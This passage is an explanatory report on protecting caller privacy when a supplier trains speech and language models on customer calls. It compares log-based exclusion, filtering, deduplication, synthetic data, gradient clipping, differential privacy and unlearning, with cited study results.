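The most reliable way to exclude payment passages is to use the event log instead of searching for digits. The log records when each secure capture started and ended, so software can cut that part of the call and a minute on either side. It can also exclude every call in which the agent opened the priority register. Neither step catches callers who mention an illness while asking about a bill, so the remaining calls still need a filter.

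Redaction software has to leave a usable record of each call, but a filter for training data can discard the whole call. Suppose a card number appears three times in a call and the detector misses each mention 2 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, redacting the detected mentions leaves at least one copy of the number in about 6 percent of such calls. Discarding every call with at least one detection leaves the number in 8 in a million. Real errors are rarely independent, so the difference will be smaller, but it should still be large enough to justify losing some harmless calls.

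Excluding subjects from the training data leaves the agent without examples of them. A model trained without calls about dialysis may interpret what callers who need priority service say less accurately than what other callers say. The supplier can fill this gap with invented calls and recordings from volunteers who have given explicit consent.

Deduplication removes repeated material. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that language models generated passages that occurred ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as passages that occurred once. The supplier should begin with its logged requests. Each one repeats the earlier turns of the call, so the supplier should keep only one full transcript per call.

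Ordinary deduplication compares whole documents or long passages, so it won't detect that a customer read out the same card number in twelve otherwise different calls. The supplier can limit such repetition by using at most two calls per account. Neither step protects a detail that occurs only once.

The supplier can also keep a real call and replace the personal details in it. The EDPB suggests using fake names and email addresses where the actual details don't matter for training. "This is Anna Berg, I'm on home dialysis" could become "This is Lena Holm, I use a stairlift". To train speech recognition, software would have to replace the audio as well as the text, or the recording and transcript wouldn't match.

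Fully synthetic calls use no customer data if the supplier creates them from its tariffs, procedures and invented customers. A language model can write the conversations and synthetic voices can read them aloud. But a language model fine-tuned on real calls may copy real details into the synthetic ones. Synthetic voices lack much of the noise and hesitation of real callers, so the supplier still needs some real speech, at least for testing.

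### Clipping without noise

Gradient clipping reduced memorization in the tests with sped-up speech. At each training step, the computer calculates a gradient, which is the direction and size of the change to the weights that would reduce the model's errors. If the gradient is larger than a set limit, clipping shrinks it to that limit and keeps its direction.

Per-core clipping takes less computation because it limits the average gradient from each processor core, which large training runs calculate anyway. The protection depends on how many recordings each core handles. With one recording per core, it limits each recording's influence separately. If a single core handled the whole batch, clipping would only make the training step smaller, without reducing any recording's influence relative to the others.

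Wang and colleagues (2024) used 128 cores with four recordings each. Clipping lowered the word error rate on difficult audiobook recordings from 3.99 to 3.80 percent. Error rates also fell in nearly all tests on Google voice search, including those with rare words. On the training recordings, the clipped model had a slightly higher error rate, 1.34 percent instead of 1.17. This fits their explanation that clipping stops the model from adapting too closely to extreme examples, such as very noisy recordings.

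These results make per-core clipping an easy choice for speech recognition, but they don't show that it protects customers when a supplier fine-tunes a language model. Clipping alone doesn't guarantee privacy, so a new attack could recover details that the tests missed.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Take two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains the electricity call and the other doesn't. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

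Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Pr means probability, and it comes from randomness that the training method adds on purpose. Epsilon (ε) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. A smaller epsilon means better privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit doesn't hold, and should be far below one divided by the number of records.

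The table shows what this means for an attacker, ignoring delta. In the middle column, the attacker starts with a 50 percent belief that the call was in the training data. In the last column, the call contains a random three-digit security code, which the attacker would otherwise have a 0.1 percent chance of guessing.

| Epsilon | Highest justified belief that the call was included | Highest chance of guessing the code |
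|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.74% |
| 8 | 99.97% | No useful limit |

The figures are upper limits, so a model with an epsilon of 8 may still resist every known attack, but the mathematical guarantee at that level offers little protection. If a supplier advertises "differential privacy" without stating epsilon, callers can't tell how strong the guarantee is.

The usual method clips the gradient of each example, adds random noise to the total and updates the weights. Clipping limits how much each example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. Software adds up the privacy loss over all training steps to calculate the final epsilon.

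The noise makes the model less accurate, and calculating separate gradients takes more memory and time. Wang and colleagues think these drawbacks could make the method impractical for large speech recognition models. Accuracy falls more with small data sets, because the same amount of noise changes an average over 2,000 calls more than an average over two million.

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, from scratch with differential privacy, using an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in ten billion. When testers gave it 50 tokens from its training data, they detected no memorization of what followed. But it performed roughly as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. A supplier could lose less performance by fine-tuning a capable existing model with differential privacy, since that model has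 already been trained on the language. The privacy guarantee would then cover only the supplier's calls, not the data used to train the original model.

### One recording and twenty

The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens. A ten-minute call can contain about 2,000 tokens, so even one call would take up two sequences.

Suppose the supplier trains with an epsilon of 0.5 per recording, and a customer appears in 20 recordings. Removing one recording can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^0.5, or about 1.65, so removing all 20 can change them by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. The attacker's highest justified belief that the customer was in the data rises from 62 percent for one recording to 99.995 percent for all 20. If the customer gave the same security code every time, the guarantee no longer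 limits the attacker's chance of guessing it.

To protect the caller, the supplier has to treat all 20 recordings as one record. The training software clips their combined contribution and adds enough noise to hide it. This usually reduces accuracy more than protecting single recordings does. A simpler alternative is to use only two calls per customer, which gives a total epsilon of 1 in this example.

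Both methods require the supplier to know which calls belong to the same person. Phone numbers are unreliable for this because families share landlines and people change their mobile numbers. Account numbers work better, but they don't identify people mentioned in other customers' calls. If a patient's wife, son and neighbor each call about his dialysis from their own accounts, his illness is in three customers' records.

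### Making a model forget a speaker

If a caller asks for erasure after their calls have been used for training, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without those calls. Training a large model from scratch again would be extremely expensive, but the supplier only needs to repeat its own fine-tuning, starting from the same original model. It could collect erasure requests and retrain at fixed intervals, if the delay is acceptable under the GDPR.

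Unlearning tries to reach the same result by adjusting the trained model. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a speech recognition model fine-tuned on recordings of 100 people reading English sentences, and tried to make it forget five of them. The method finds the typical pattern that each of those five voices produces in a middle layer of the model, then changes the weights to push that person's recordings away from it. Meanwhile, the model keeps training on the other 95 speakers so that its transcription doesn't get worse.

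The researchers compared the result with a model retrained without the five speakers. The membership score in the table comes from a test of whether a speaker was in the training data.

| Model | Membership score, forgotten speakers | Word errors, forgotten speakers | Word errors, new speakers | Membership score, remaining speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 8.90% | 7.69% | 70.4% |
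| After unlearning | 52.6% | 9.55% | 7.30% | 74.8% |
| Retrained without the five | 52.7% | 11.05% | 7.06% | 69.8% |

By this test, the five speakers were as hard to detect as if the model had never trained on them, and the model could still transcribe their speech. With two older methods, the model got more than 99 percent of these speakers' words wrong. But after unlearning, the other 95 speakers were easier to detect than before, so honoring the five requests may have slightly reduced the others' privacy.

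The test also covered only voices, and a model that no longer recognizes a caller's voice could still retain the card number that the caller read out. Ok and colleagues used a simple classifier as the attacker, and a stronger one might find traces that it missed. Their five speakers read prepared sentences in good recording conditions, which is very different from a year of phone calls.

Unlearning also requires recordings of the person the model should forget. A supplier that has already deleted the caller's recordings, as it should, can't use this method.

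### What each measure guarantees

The measures differ most in what the supplier can prove about them later.

| Measure | Guarantee | Cost in accuracy | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding passages by event log | The logged passages are absent, if the log is correct | Less practice with excluded subjects | Compare the log with the training set |
| Filtering | None | Small if few calls are lost | Have people listen to a sample |
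| Deduplication | None for details that occur once | Usually small | Count repeated details and calls per account |
| Synthetic calls | No customer data, if their creation involved none | Weaker on real speech | Review how the supplier made them |
| Clipping without noise | None | None in the 2024 speech study | Test with planted recordings |
| Differential privacy | A limit on the influence of each recording or caller | Often the largest | Review the training code and noise settings |
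| Unlearning | None | Small in the 2026 study | Run membership tests, ideally against a retrained model |
| Retraining without the caller | The caller's own recordings have no influence | Usually small | Check the list of calls used |

Querying a finished model isn't enough to confirm differential privacy. Recordings planted in the training data can expose a programming error if the model memorizes them more strongly than epsilon allows, but passing this test doesn't prove that the code is correct.

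Several of the other checks need the training set, and so does retraining, but keeping it means storing thousands of calls that the supplier might otherwise delete. After testing and accepting a model, the supplier could instead keep only the call numbers, the training settings and the test results. It could still tell a caller whether a model was trained on their call, but to remove that call's influence it would have to discard the fine-tuned model and train a new one on more recent calls.
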